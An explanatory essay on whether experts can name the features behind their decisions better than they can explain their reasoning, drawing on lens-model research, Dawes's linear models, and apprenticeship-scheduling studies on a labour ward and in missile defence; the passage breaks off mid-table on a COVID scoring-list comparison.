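# What Experts Can Tell a Machine: Naming Features and Explaining Decisions

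## What does it mean to name features without explaining the reasoning?

Knowledge elicitation means getting experts to put what they know into words or data that other people or a program can use. Engineers have done it in fields including medicine, scheduling and robotics. In one common approach, the experts list what they look at in a case, and a learning program works out from past cases how those things lead to a decision.

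This division of labour assumes that experts can name the features of a case that matter to their decisions but have much more trouble explaining how they get from those features to a decision. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) make this claim in passing in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, to justify a method that learns to schedule from records of experts at work. They write that experts are "adept at describing" the features they use but find it harder to describe how they reason about them, and they cite two papers from 2006.

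The claim is empirical, and either half could be wrong independently of the other. Experts might list the wrong features or omit some they rely on. They might also be able to explain their reasoning rather well, in which case a designer who asks only for a list loses information.

An older, similar-sounding claim comes from the psychologist Dawes (1979), who wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". This concerns how well experts combine features and leaves open how well they can describe the way they do it. A doctor could weigh symptoms well without being able to explain how, or weigh them badly and still describe the method accurately.

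### Features, weights and procedures

A feature, which judgment researchers call a cue, is a measurable property of a case that may bear on a decision. Examples are a patient's temperature, the deadline of a task and the share of workers who are idle. Naming a feature does not settle what value goes into the program, because sometimes measuring it takes an expert, and experts can disagree. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) had six examiners look at the same ultrasound images of 149 growths in the parotid, a salivary gland, and describe each growth on the same template. At least five of the six chose the same category for the growth's boundary in 127 cases. In the other 22, fewer than five agreed.

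A weight is how strongly one feature moves a decision. In the simplest arrangement each feature $x$ has a weight $w$, and the expert (or program) acts when the weighted sum reaches some threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k \ge \text{threshold}$$

A decision procedure turns features into a decision. It consists of any weights, thresholds and exceptions, and the order in which features are checked. Some procedures have no weights. *A fast and frugal algorithm to strengthen diagnosis and treatment decisions*, a clinical paper on bacteria in the urine of patients with catheters, describes procedures made of a search rule (where to look for cues), a stopping rule (when to stop looking) and a decision rule.

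Two experts can name the same features but use very different procedures. In an invented example, two triage nurses decide which patients a doctor must see at once. Both say they look at pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, and fever. Nurse A takes the pain score, adds 2 if the patient has a fever, and sends the patient in if the total is 8 or more. Nurse B sends in anyone who has a fever or whose pain is above 5.

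| Patient | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Pain 7, no fever | Total 7: waits | Seen at once |
| Pain 3, fever | Total 5: waits | Seen at once |
| Pain 6, fever | Total 8: seen at once | Seen at once |
| Pain 5, no fever | Total 5: waits | Waits |

The nurses disagree on eight of the 22 possible combinations of pain and fever. In all eight, nurse B sends the patient in and nurse A does not. Someone who had only the list of features would have no reason to expect this.

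The parotid examiners are a similar case from real life. Pillong and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each examiner's verdicts of benign or malignant. For two examiners the tree used only the patient's history of tumours, and for one it used only the boundary of the growth. For the remaining three it split on boundary first and then, where the boundary was sharp, on history. The researchers stress that the trees approximate the examiners' verdicts and don't show how they think. When they refitted the trees on parts of the data, the first split was always on boundary or tumour history, but the full shape of an examiner's tree was less stable.

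Pain and fever are hand-designed features, which a person chose and defined before any learning took place. A program builds learned features itself from raw data, such as the full trace of a heart monitor. In their review *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent described designing features by hand as a use of "human ingenuity and prior knowledge" to make up for the learning algorithms of the day, which were poor at extracting useful information themselves. They hoped to reduce the need for it because it was slow. Programs that handle images, speech and text now mostly learn their own features, but lists like the nurses' are still used where records are few or where people want to read and check the inputs.

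### Four tests of what experts say

The claim that experts know which features matter can mean several things, and researchers check these meanings in different ways. The names in this table are convenient labels.

| Test | What it asks | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Do the named features predict what really happens? | Do pain and fever predict which patients get worse? |
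| Decision test | Do the named features predict what the expert decides? | Do pain and fever predict whom this nurse sends in? |
| Weight test | Do the expert's stated weights match the weights that a model recovers from the decisions? | Does fever count for as much as the nurse thinks it does? |
| Rule test | Do the expert's stated rules give the same decisions on the same cases? | Does "fever, or pain above 5" pick out the patients whom nurse B sent in? |

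The outcome and decision tests address whether experts can name the features, while the weight and rule tests address whether they can explain the reasoning. Recovering weights from a person's decisions is called policy capturing.

It is easy to slide from the outcome test to the decision test. The psychologist Egon Brunswik kept them apart with his lens model, which Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, write in its usual modern form as two equations over the same features $X_j$:

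$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j}X_j + \epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i = \sum_j \beta_{i,j}X_j + \epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_e$ is the true outcome, $Y_i$ is the individual's judgment, and each has its own weights $\beta$ and its own error $\epsilon$. Nothing forces the two sets of weights to agree. If the errors are unrelated to each other, the correlation between judgment and outcome is a product:

$$r_a = G \times R_e \times R_i$$

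$R_e$ measures how well the features predict the outcome (the outcome test), and $R_i$ measures how well they predict the judgments (the decision test). $G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums. An expert's features could score 0.8 on the outcome test and 0.9 on the decision test, but if $G$ were zero, the expert's judgments would still be useless as forecasts.

In a study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists coded nine features on 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated how severe each case was. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists the correlation between those ratings and the patients' survival as −0.001, so the ratings were close to worthless for predicting survival. Yet Dawes reports that the coded features did predict survival when a regression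 combined them. That result alone doesn't show which features drove the pathologists' ratings.

Experts can also give a feature more weight than it has in patients' outcomes. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, gave 97 nurses and nursing students 25 real cases, each described by the same five vital signs, and asked which patients were at risk of getting rapidly worse. They calculated each sign's share of the total influence on the judgments and on the outcomes, with the five shares adding up to 1. On paper cases, temperature had a median share of 0.149 in the nurses' judgments but 0.052 in the outcomes. Level of consciousness had a smaller share in the judgments (0.245) than in the outcomes (0.301).

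Temperature's share may partly reflect the influence of other signs, because Yang and Thompson computed the shares from simple correlations, which don't separate signs that tend to rise together. When they added temperature to a model that already predicted the pooled judgments from heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness, the predictions did not improve.

Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), raises the related possibility that the factors clinicians think they attend to may not be the ones that really matter to them. A list of the factors they name could then pass the outcome test and fail the decision test. Conversely, an astrologer may be able to state exactly how he gets from a birth date to a horoscope, and so pass every test of his own decisions, even though the birth date predicts nothing about the client's life.

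Even a perfect result on the decision test does not reveal the procedure behind a person's judgments. Hoffman (1960) gave an algebraic example in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. If a judge's ratings follow $X + Y$, then for positive scores they also follow $\sqrt{X^2 + 2XY + Y^2}$, which is equal to it, so no number of ratings can reveal which expression the judge is computing. Hoffman compared this to calcite and aragonite, minerals with the same chemical formula but different crystals, and borrowed the mineralogists' word "paramorphic" for a model that matches a person's judgments without claiming to match the process behind them. Scholten and colleagues repeat a further criticism from Gerd Gigerenzer and Elke Kurz, that a regression leaves out the order in which someone looks at the features and the point at which they stop looking.

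A person can also pass either the weight test or the rule test and fail the other, as the triage nurses show. Suppose that all 22 combinations of pain and fever are equally common. Nurse A states her rule correctly. Asked to divide 100 points between the features, she gives most of them to fever, because her rule doubles it. But pain ranges over ten points and fever adds two at most, so pain accounts for about 91% of the variation in her totals. She passes the rule test and fails the weight test. Nurse B passes the weight test, because she knows that fever sways her more than pain does, but she fails the rule test. She writes "fever and pain above 5" when she actually follows "fever or pain above 5", and the written rule gives the wrong decision for 11 of the 22 combinations.

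In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately the same people could report both how much each attribute had counted in their choices and what method they had used to choose. Participants chose 100 times between homes to rent, or between films, and then reported both. The weights they stated correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study. Only 35 to 47% of participants identified the whole method correctly, where guessing would have given about 17%. They were members of the public choosing what they liked, so we can't assume the numbers apply to a surgeon or a scheduler. Still, the results are a reason to test the claim that people cannot explain their decisions rather than assume it.

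A good score on the rule test can also mislead. One of the judges in Hoffman's paper, Psychologist D, rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said that some scores mattered only in pairs, and mostly at the extremes. Hoffman turned D's description into a formula, used a computer to fit the weights, and got a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings. But a plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91, so the 0.88 is weak evidence that D knew how he made his ratings. D was only one judge, and Hoffman was careful not to conclude much from his case. Still, the result is a good reason to run a plain weighted sum alongside any rule test.

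### What a learner can repair

For someone building a decision system, mistakes about weights and mistakes about features have very different consequences. Suppose a designer copies nurse A's rule but sets the weight of fever at 5 instead of 2. A patient with pain 3 and a fever now scores 8, and the program sends him in. Nurse A's records show that such patients wait. Each such case is evidence that the weight is too high, and a learning program will lower it. The new weight may not be exactly 2, but that doesn't matter to the designer, because any weight from 2 up to just below 3 produces the same decision as hers for every patient.

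Suppose that nurse A also sends in anyone who looks pale and clammy, but nobody put this on the list. Two patients arrive with pain 4 and no fever, and she sends in only the one who is pale and clammy. The program receives the same two numbers for both patients, so it must treat them alike, whatever weights it has learned. More records of the same kind will not help. The best it can do is predict whichever decision is more common for pain 4 and no fever. If the list included heart rate, and pale patients tended to have a fast pulse, the program could use heart rate as a substitute for as long as the two stayed correlated.

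Crude weights can do surprisingly well when the features are good. Dawes predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love, without fitting any weights. In a group of 27 people at the University of Oregon, the result correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings of happiness. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, remarks that in such models some expertise has been "smuggled into the choice of variables". A model that used monthly rainfall in Nigeria instead of arguments and lovemaking would have been equally simple but useless for predicting how happy couples were.

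A designer who asks experts for features and leaves the rest to a program relies heavily on the experts' ability to name the right features. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the listed features contain enough information for good scheduling decisions. They leave it to future work to have the program learn its own features.

Roboticists have tried to build robots that detect when a feature is missing from their list. A robot can learn its reward function, the formula that scores how well it is doing, from the corrections people make when they push its arm onto a better path. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) addresses corrections that no weighting of the designer's features can explain. The robot treats such a correction as a sign that a feature is missing and prompts the person to teach it. The person then guides the arm from positions where the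 feature is strong to positions where it is weak, and doesn't have to define the feature in words. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to cases where people teach the features one at a time before the robot learns how to combine them.

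## What can a program learn when experts supply the features?

On the labour ward of a Boston hospital, a resource nurse decides which room each patient goes to and which nurse looks after her. The resource nurse can also call in extra staff, move nurses between roles and delay planned caesarean sections when the ward gets too busy. Resource nurses make these decisions using experience and a whiteboard. At any time there are about 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients. Gombolay and colleagues calculated that a program planning 12 hours ahead, minute by minute, would have to consider more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possibilities in the worst case.

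One way to automate such a job is to ask the nurses for their rules and write them into a program. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Apprenticeship scheduling*, considered this too laborious and instead had a program learn from records of experts at work, as an apprentice learns by watching.

Many programs that learn from demonstrations first work out a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then search for the decisions that score best under it. Apprenticeship scheduling predicts the expert's next choice directly, without a reward function, because the search becomes impractical in a problem this large.

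### How apprenticeship scheduling works

The program goes through the record one decision at a time. For each decision, it has two kinds of features. Task features describe a single task, for example its deadline or duration. Context features describe the whole situation, for example the share of workers who are idle.

The record shows which task the expert chose, but it doesn't show how she would have ranked the tasks she passed over. All the program knows is that she preferred one task to each of the others, so it compares the chosen task with the others one by one. Suppose the chosen task is due in 10 minutes and is 3 metres away, while another task is due in 25 minutes and is 1 metre away. The program subtracts the features in both directions:

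| Subtraction | Deadline | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen minus passed over | 10 − 25 = −15 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 1 |
| Passed over minus chosen | 25 − 10 = +15 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

The label 1 means the expert preferred the task on the left of the subtraction. The program learns from this pair that being 15 minutes more urgent can outweigh being 2 metres farther away. If 20 tasks are waiting, a single decision gives 19 such pairs and 38 training examples. Gombolay and colleagues borrowed pairwise learning from research on ranking web pages.

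A priority classifier then trains on these examples. It can be any standard learning program that sorts cases into two classes, such as a decision tree. Given two tasks $i$ and $j$, it estimates how likely the expert is to prefer $i$. When a new decision comes up, the scheduler compares every task with all the others and picks the one with the highest total:

$$\text{next task} = \arg\max_i \sum_j f_{\text{priority}}(i,j)$$

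The totals can produce odd results. Suppose the classifier gives task A a 0.55 chance of beating B and a 0.5 chance of beating C, and gives B a 0.9 chance of beating C. A's total is 1.05 and B's is 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, so the scheduler picks B even though the classifier slightly favours A over B. The classifier's preferences can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Gombolay and colleagues point out both problems and leave measuring their effects to future work.

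Experts sometimes leave a worker idle while tasks are waiting, so the scheduler starts the top task only if a separate classifier predicts that the expert would act. The classifier trains on moments when the expert started a task, labelled 1, and moments when she started nothing, labelled 0. Its inputs are the task's own features and the context features, with no subtraction.

The priority classifier also has to leave context features out of the subtraction. If 40% of workers are idle, that figure is the same whichever task the expert picks, so subtracting would give 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 in every example and lose the information. The program instead attaches the context unchanged to the differences, so the example above becomes (0.4, −15, +2).

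This matters whenever an expert's priorities depend on the situation. Suppose she takes the most urgent task when her workers move fast and the nearest one when they move slowly. She faces the same two tasks on two different days:

| Speed of workers | Task she picks | Example without speed | Example with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres per second | Due in 10, distance 3 | (−15, +2), label 1 | (3, −15, +2), label 1 |
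| 0.5 metres per second | Due in 25, distance 1 | (−15, +2), label 0 | (0.5, −15, +2), label 0 |

Identical inputs have opposite labels when the speed is left out, so no classifier can label both correctly. Adding speed as a feature lets a decision tree split on it first and then learn a different priority for each case.

Subtraction can lose information about tasks too. Deadlines of 10 and 25 minutes differ by 15 minutes, as do deadlines of 100 and 115 minutes, but an expert who ignores any deadline more than an hour away would consider only the first pair. Gombolay and colleagues say that the designer must divide up the features so that subtraction doesn't discard anything important. To do this well, the designer needs to know something about how the expert reasons, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

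### Synthetic problems and missile defence

Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on a mock expert, a program whose rules they had written themselves. It assigned 20 tasks to two workers on a 20-by-20 grid, and it changed its rule to suit the problem:

| Situation | How the mock expert picks a task | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Workers move at 1 metre per second or less | Smallest weighted combination of distance and angle | Speed, distance, angle |
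| Workers are faster, but many tasks need the same equipment | Equipment in heavy demand, with credit for an early deadline | Competition for equipment, number of tasks sharing it, deadline |
| Anything else | Earliest deadline | Deadline |

The best learner was a decision tree trained on pairs of tasks. When the mock expert scheduled a task, the tree picked the right task at the right time in 95% of cases. When the expert scheduled nothing, the tree predicted this in 96% of cases. Learners that scored each task separately, or took in all the tasks' features at once, did worse.

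The tree also needed few examples. After the researchers tuned how finely it could divide the data, it averaged at least 90% on both measures when trained on five perfect schedules. It reached the same level with 15 schedules in which the mock expert chose a task at random 20% of the time.

These are good results, but the learner had a big advantage because its list of features included everything in the right-hand column of the table, along with a few extras such as whether a piece of equipment was free. The researchers knew what belonged on the list because they had written the rules. So the test shows that a program can recover priorities that change with the situation when its list of features is complete. Its robustness to mistakes doesn't remove the need for a complete list. Random mistakes push the tree in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas an expert who relies on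 an unlisted feature deviates consistently from what the listed features would predict.

The next test used real people playing a training game called Strike Group Defender, in which players protect a ship from missiles by launching decoys. A hot decoy, for example, can draw away a heat-seeking missile. Timing and position matter, because a decoy that works against one missile can send another into the ship. Players gained 10,000 points for each missile they neutralised and lost 5,000 for each hit on the ship. Smaller adjustments reflected the cost of decoys and how long missiles spent chasing the decoys or the ship.

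The researchers collected 311 games by 35 people, who ranged from generally knowledgeable to professionally experienced in missile defence. They picked 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. For each scenario, they trained a decision tree on successful games from the other 15, then had it play that scenario. The trees scored 87,540 on average, against 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average player in 12 of the 16 scenarios.

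The paper gives $p < 0.011$ for this 12-to-4 result, but that is the probability of getting 13 or more wins out of 16 by luck. The probability of 12 or more is about 0.038, which still passes the 5% threshold the researchers had set. The tree learned only from games in which the ship escaped unharmed, so it was copying successful play while competing against average play.

The features in this test already contained much of the reasoning. They recorded whether a decoy would distract a missile, lure it into the ship or leave it unaffected. Filling in these values requires knowing how each type of missile responds to each type of decoy. A captain who told a designer to look at "whether this decoy will send a missile into us" would be naming a feature, but would also be explaining much of the reasoning. How much the program has left to learn depends on how much of that reasoning the designer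 has already put into the features.

Gombolay and colleagues also used the learned schedules as starting points for an optimiser, a program that searches for the best possible schedule. On the missile problem, the optimiser found the best schedule 6.7 times faster on average with these starting points than without them. When they trained on scenarios with 10 missiles and tested on ones with 20, it was 9.5 times faster.

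In this arrangement, mistakes in the learned priorities increase computing time, because the optimiser keeps searching until it has a schedule that is provably the best or very close to it. But the schedule is best only according to a formula that somebody has written, and if the designer leaves a consideration out of that formula, the schedule will not reflect it, however good the search.

### The labour ward and its cardiac room

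For the hospital test, the researchers built a detailed on-screen simulation of the ward where nurses could manage pretend patients. They spent a year designing it and held workshops with nurses, doctors and medical students to make sure it captured the resource nurse's job. Seven experienced resource nurses then played it for two and a half hours in total, which covered 60 simulated hours on the ward and gave the program about 3,013 decisions to learn from.

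Next, 15 other nurses played the simulation with advice from the program. Whenever a new patient arrived, the program recommended a ward, a bed and a nurse, and the player could accept or reject it. Each nurse played one session with good advice and one with bad advice. For bad advice, the program chose the assignment with the *lowest* priority total. Some of these assignments were impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied bed. In other cases, the researchers limited the program to assignments that were possible but poor, such as giving a new patient to the busier of two nurses.

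| Advice | Recommendations | Nurses' response |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 129 | Accepted 114 (88.4%) |
| Bad | 127 | Rejected 112 (88.2%) |

The program had clearly learned something about running the ward, since its high and low priorities matched what new nurses would and wouldn't accept. But accepting advice is a looser standard than the decision test, under which a program must predict what the expert would do. A nurse may accept a bed she wouldn't have picked herself if it is good enough.

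The rejections are even harder to interpret. Gombolay and colleagues give one rejection rate for all the bad advice, so we can't tell how often the nurses rejected a poor plan and how often an impossible one. The advice also stayed good or bad for a whole session, so a nurse who had just seen the program recommend an occupied bed had good reason to distrust its next suggestion. Since the patients were simulated, the test cannot show whether real patients would have been better off.

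*Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2016), a related study with nurses, compared advice from a robot with advice from a computer and found similar error rates. It also describes a pilot demonstration in which a robot assisted resource nurses on a real labour ward.

Some of the good advice that nurses turned down in the simulation failed to account for heart-monitoring equipment, which only one room on the ward had. The researchers didn't know about the equipment when the test began, and the program had no feature for it, so it sometimes sent patients with heart conditions to rooms that were usable but less suitable. The researchers later learned about the equipment from the nurses.

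The program learns by comparing options, so it can't learn from a choice between two that differ only in a feature the experts didn't list. Suppose two free rooms match on every listed feature, but only one has heart monitors, and a resource nurse puts a heart patient there. The program subtracts the features of the other room from those of the chosen one, gets a row of zeros and labels it 1. It then subtracts in the other direction, gets the same row and labels it 0. Because identical rows have opposite labels, the program learns nothing from the nurse's sensible decision.

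The researchers' description of the problem already listed a patient's other illnesses among the facts that a resource nurse considers, along with such things as the stage of pregnancy and the time of the last examination. But the researchers didn't know which room had the monitors. The nurses could put this into words, and eventually did, but it hadn't come up during a year of design work and workshops with them. A nurse who has worked on a ward for years may not think to mention such a fact until she sees someone send a heart patient to the wrong room.

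Gombolay and colleagues offer the story as an anecdote and don't count how many of the 15 good recommendations that were rejected it explains. Still, it gives some reason to doubt their view that relying on experts to name the features is "a reasonable limitation". They conclude that a program should be more active in finding out which features it needs.

### PTIME and stated preferences

Gombolay and colleagues contrast their approach with PTIME, an assistant for arranging office meetings. By their account, its developers used extensive questionnaires to learn workers' scheduling preferences and turned the answers into a formula for scoring meeting times. A program then searched for the time with the best score. About a decade into the work, users accepted only 60% of PTIME's suggestions.

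PTIME's own developers describe a system that both asked people and watched them, although the finding above, next to the 88% on the labour ward, seems to favour watching alone. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) reports that they began by interviewing managers, administrative staff and researchers at their own organisation, and also asked them to record their schedules and meeting requests for a week. People considered broadly the same factors, such as how urgent a meeting was and who would be there, but how much each factor mattered varied considerably from person to person.

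From these interviews and earlier research, the developers settled on seven criteria, including the length of a meeting, its location, its participants and any clash with existing meetings. They scored each possible schedule with a formula that can be written as:

$$F = \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\min(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is how well the schedule does on criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is the weight of that criterion. The second sum lets criteria interact, which a plain weighted sum cannot do. If $a_{ij}$ is positive, doing well on both $i$ and $j$ raises the score by more than the two weights alone would. Seven criteria need 7 weights and 21 pair coefficients, or 28 numbers in all.

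Few people could state 28 such numbers, so Berry and colleagues had users sort the criteria on a screen into four groups by importance, and a program calculated coefficients to match. If someone's statements contradicted each other, the program relaxed or dropped some of them. PTIME then adjusted the coefficients as the user chose between the schedules it offered.

*Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) reports that PTIME typically showed 10 schedules and learned from the difference between the one the user selected and the ones the user didn't. Apprenticeship scheduling uses much the same evidence. The main difference is that PTIME starts from weights based on what people say and then corrects them, while apprenticeship scheduling gets its priorities entirely from decisions.

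The gap between 60% and 88% could therefore have many causes. Arranging a meeting means dealing with other people's calendars and wishes, and accepting a suggestion in a simulation commits nobody to anything. Yorke-Smith also reports that PTIME's developers came to think their evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the system was useful and easy to use. In a fairer comparison, the resource nurses would have written down their rules, and the researchers would have run those rules on the same simulated patients and checked whether other nurses accepted the results. Gombolay and colleagues report no such test. Their experiments show that a program can learn priorities without an explanation from the experts, but not how good an explanation the experts could have given.

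PTIME also shows that a feature people name may still be left out of the program. In the interviews, people mentioned stability, often meaning how many times a meeting had already moved. Berry and colleagues considered adding a measure of schedule stability but left it out because the richer model would have been too difficult for their program to solve, a problem that better interview questions would not have fixed.

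### Learning from experts who disagree

Besides learned features, Gombolay and colleagues wanted a method that copes better with experts who use different strategies. Gombolay's group later made progress on this. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Paleja, Silva and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with drivers teaching a car to overtake. If some pass on the left and others on the right, a program that averages them will drive straight into the car in front.

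Their solution, called a personalised neural tree, gives each expert a personal code, a short list of numbers that the program learns along with the tree. The code goes into each training example next to the context features:

$$[\text{personal code},\ \text{context},\ \text{chosen task} - \text{other task}]$$

The subtraction leaves out an expert's code, as it does the context, because both are the same whichever task she picks and would cancel out. For a new expert, the program starts with the average of the codes it already has and adjusts it after each of her decisions, while the tree stays fixed.

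During training, each branching point in the tree sends a case partly one way and partly the other, which lets the program improve the tree in small steps. The researchers then convert it into an ordinary decision tree, in which each branching point uses only its most important feature and sends each case entirely one way. In a study with 20 university students, participants worked out the predictions of these trees faster and more accurately than those of a neural network.

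To test the method on scheduling, Paleja and colleagues created mock experts who gave different weights to deadlines and distance. Some also preferred high-numbered tasks, and others low-numbered ones. The program trained on 150 schedules and then predicted the choices of 100 mock experts it had not seen. It was right 96% of the time, and the converted tree was right 99.7% of the time. The original apprenticeship scheduler was right 45.5% of the time.

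That gap probably overstates the benefit of personal codes. In this comparison, the original scheduler's pairs used only an identifying code for each task, whereas the method Gombolay and colleagues described in 2018 uses differences in task features such as deadline and distance. Some of the shortfall may come from these poorer inputs and some from treating all experts alike, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

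Another test involved a taxi driver who can pick up passengers in a city, where there may be traffic on the way, or in a village, where there may be a long wait. Paleja and colleagues collected 98 sets of rules from people, in the form of decision trees. Of these, 28 failed to complete the task, and the researchers used the other 70 to generate demonstrations. The personalised tree predicted 88% of the decisions, compared with 76% for the original scheduler, though converting it into an ordinary tree cut its score to 78%. Because the demonstrations came from running the written rules, the 88% measures how well the program could recover those rules, not whether the people who wrote them would follow them when driving.

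The personal code is a learned feature, but it describes the expert, not the task. Designers still choose the task features, which in the scheduling test included whether a task was available, how far away it was and whether the tasks it depended on were finished. On the labour ward, a nurse's personal code would be the same for every room, so the program could not have used it to identify the room with the heart monitors.

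## How good are the features that experts name?

Gombolay and colleagues cite two papers from 2006 for their claim that experts describe features well and reasoning poorly. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked people which words would help a program sort documents by topic. Cheng, Wei and Tseng (2006), in *Feature Selection for Medical Data Mining*, compared features chosen by experts with features selected automatically. Both papers are relevant to the outcome test, which checks whether the named features predict the right answer.

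### The two studies behind the claim

A program that sorts documents usually learns from examples that a person has labelled, for instance as "baseball" or "hockey". Raghavan and colleagues wanted to reduce the labelling by having the person also point out useful words. They picked five sorting tasks that a non-expert could follow, including telling baseball posts from hockey posts and finding news stories about Hurricane Mitch. For each task, they ranked words and short phrases by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a term appears in a document reduces uncertainty about the document's topic. They mixed the top 20 terms with others from much lower in the ranking and showed them to participants one at a time. Participants marked each term as relevant, or as "not relevant/don't know".

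The participants identified more than half of the most relevant features, and judging a feature took them about a fifth as long as judging a document. Some relevant words were obscure enough to miss. For example, "ct" (cents) is a strong clue that a story is about company earnings, but a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation has no reason to mark it.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an email filter, but it is weak evidence about experts. Six of the eight participants were graduate students, two worked for an IT company, and none had worked with these collections of documents before. They also had an easier task than an expert who has to write a list of features, because they only had to recognise good features, not think of them. On the labour ward, nobody had put "has heart monitors" on the list of facts about rooms, though a resource nurse who saw it there would probably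 have marked it as relevant.

The study also didn't test whether people can explain their reasoning. Participants marked words, sorted documents and filled in a form about how difficult the task was, but nobody asked them how they got from the words to a topic. Raghavan and colleagues remark that a person and a statistical program "probably use very different processes" to sort documents, but they offer this as a reason to doubt that people's choices of words would help the program.

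Cheng and colleagues did study experts, in this case cardiologists. As Hanselle, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) report in *Comparing Humans and Algorithms in Feature Ranking*, using only the features that the cardiologists chose, individually or as a group, could give more accurate predictions than using every feature, but automatic selection did better still. The study compared ways to select features, so it doesn't show how well cardiologists explain their decisions.

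Together, the two papers support the claim that people can quickly pick out many useful features. They don't show that experts are better at this than a computer, and they provide no evidence that experts find their reasoning harder to describe.

### Good features and poor overall judgments

Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease is a better reason to trust experts with features. The features that pathologists coded predicted survival, but their overall ratings didn't. Dawes adds that all the patients had died, so there was an actual survival time to compare with each rating. The doctors had evidently recorded useful information that was missing from their overall ratings.

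There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. The doctors were rating how severe the disease was, which is not quite the same as predicting survival. Dawes also doesn't say how strongly the coded features predicted survival. Even if all nine features were worthless, a regression fitted to 193 patients would typically show a correlation of about 0.2 with survival in those same patients, because it can adjust nine weights to fit chance patterns. Still, the sample was a reasonable size. Einhorn had about 21 patients per feature, and Dawes's rule of thumb is that a regression needs 15 to 20 before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

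Dawes uses the study to illustrate experts' skill in knowing what to look for, but he describes doctors measuring features on a slide, which someone can do well without being able to list the features to measure. His other example is chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones are worth considering. A player could have this perceptual skill without being able to tell a programmer what to measure.

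Job interviews and similar assessments also raise the question of how to combine an expert's impressions. *Making decisions from an interview* used a large database of structured interviews that also recorded a relevant outcome. A formula that combined the interviewers' ratings of separate qualities predicted the outcome better than their overall judgment did.

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) tested how good such a formula has to be. He had an assistant choose the weights at random but keep their direction fixed, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They built 10,000 random formulas for each comparison. The table gives the average correlation with the true answer. The regression figures for the psychiatric and student predictions come from cases not used to fit the weights.

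| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values given to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

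The random formulas did at least as well as the judges in every row. Some of the gaps are less certain. For example, the 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students. Dawes concluded that people's only role in such predictions should be to decide which variables to include.

The judges hadn't chosen the variables, so this isn't proof that experts choose variables well. The psychiatric predictions used the 11 scores of a standard personality test, and the experimenters had made up the formula for the ellipses.

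Even the random formulas needed the correct direction for each feature. An expert who says that fever makes an infection more likely has told the designer more than one who says only "look at fever". If the direction is wrong, equal weights will make the predictions worse.

### A COVID score with a misleading feature

Hanselle and colleagues found an example of this in a score that medical experts had agreed on for detecting COVID-19. They had records of 696 patients, 63 of whom tested positive. Each record had 11 yes-or-no features. Ten were symptoms, and the eleventh recorded whether the patient had been in contact with an infected person.

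The researchers turned the features into scoring lists. A scoring list checks one feature at a time, adds or subtracts points if the patient has it, and gives a probability of infection based on the total so far. In one example, a patient with fatigue has a probability of 0.3. It rises to 0.4 if she also has a fever and falls to 0.2 if she doesn't. A doctor can stop as soon as the answer is clear enough, so a good list puts the most informative features first.

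To compare lists, Hanselle and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty remained, on average, after each step:

$$E = \sum_T \frac{N_T}{N}\,H(\hat p(T)), \qquad H(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

Here $N_T$ of the $N$ patients have a total of $T$ points, and $\hat p(T)$ is the probability of infection that the list gives them. $H$ is highest when the probability is one half and zero when it is 0 or 1, so a lower $E$ is better.

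They built five kinds of list:

| Who or what set the order | Who or what set the points |
|---|---|
| A program, from the data | The same program |
| Medical experts | The same experts |
| Members of the public, individually | A program, from the data |
| Members of the public, in groups of three | A program, from the data |
| Chance | A program, from the data |

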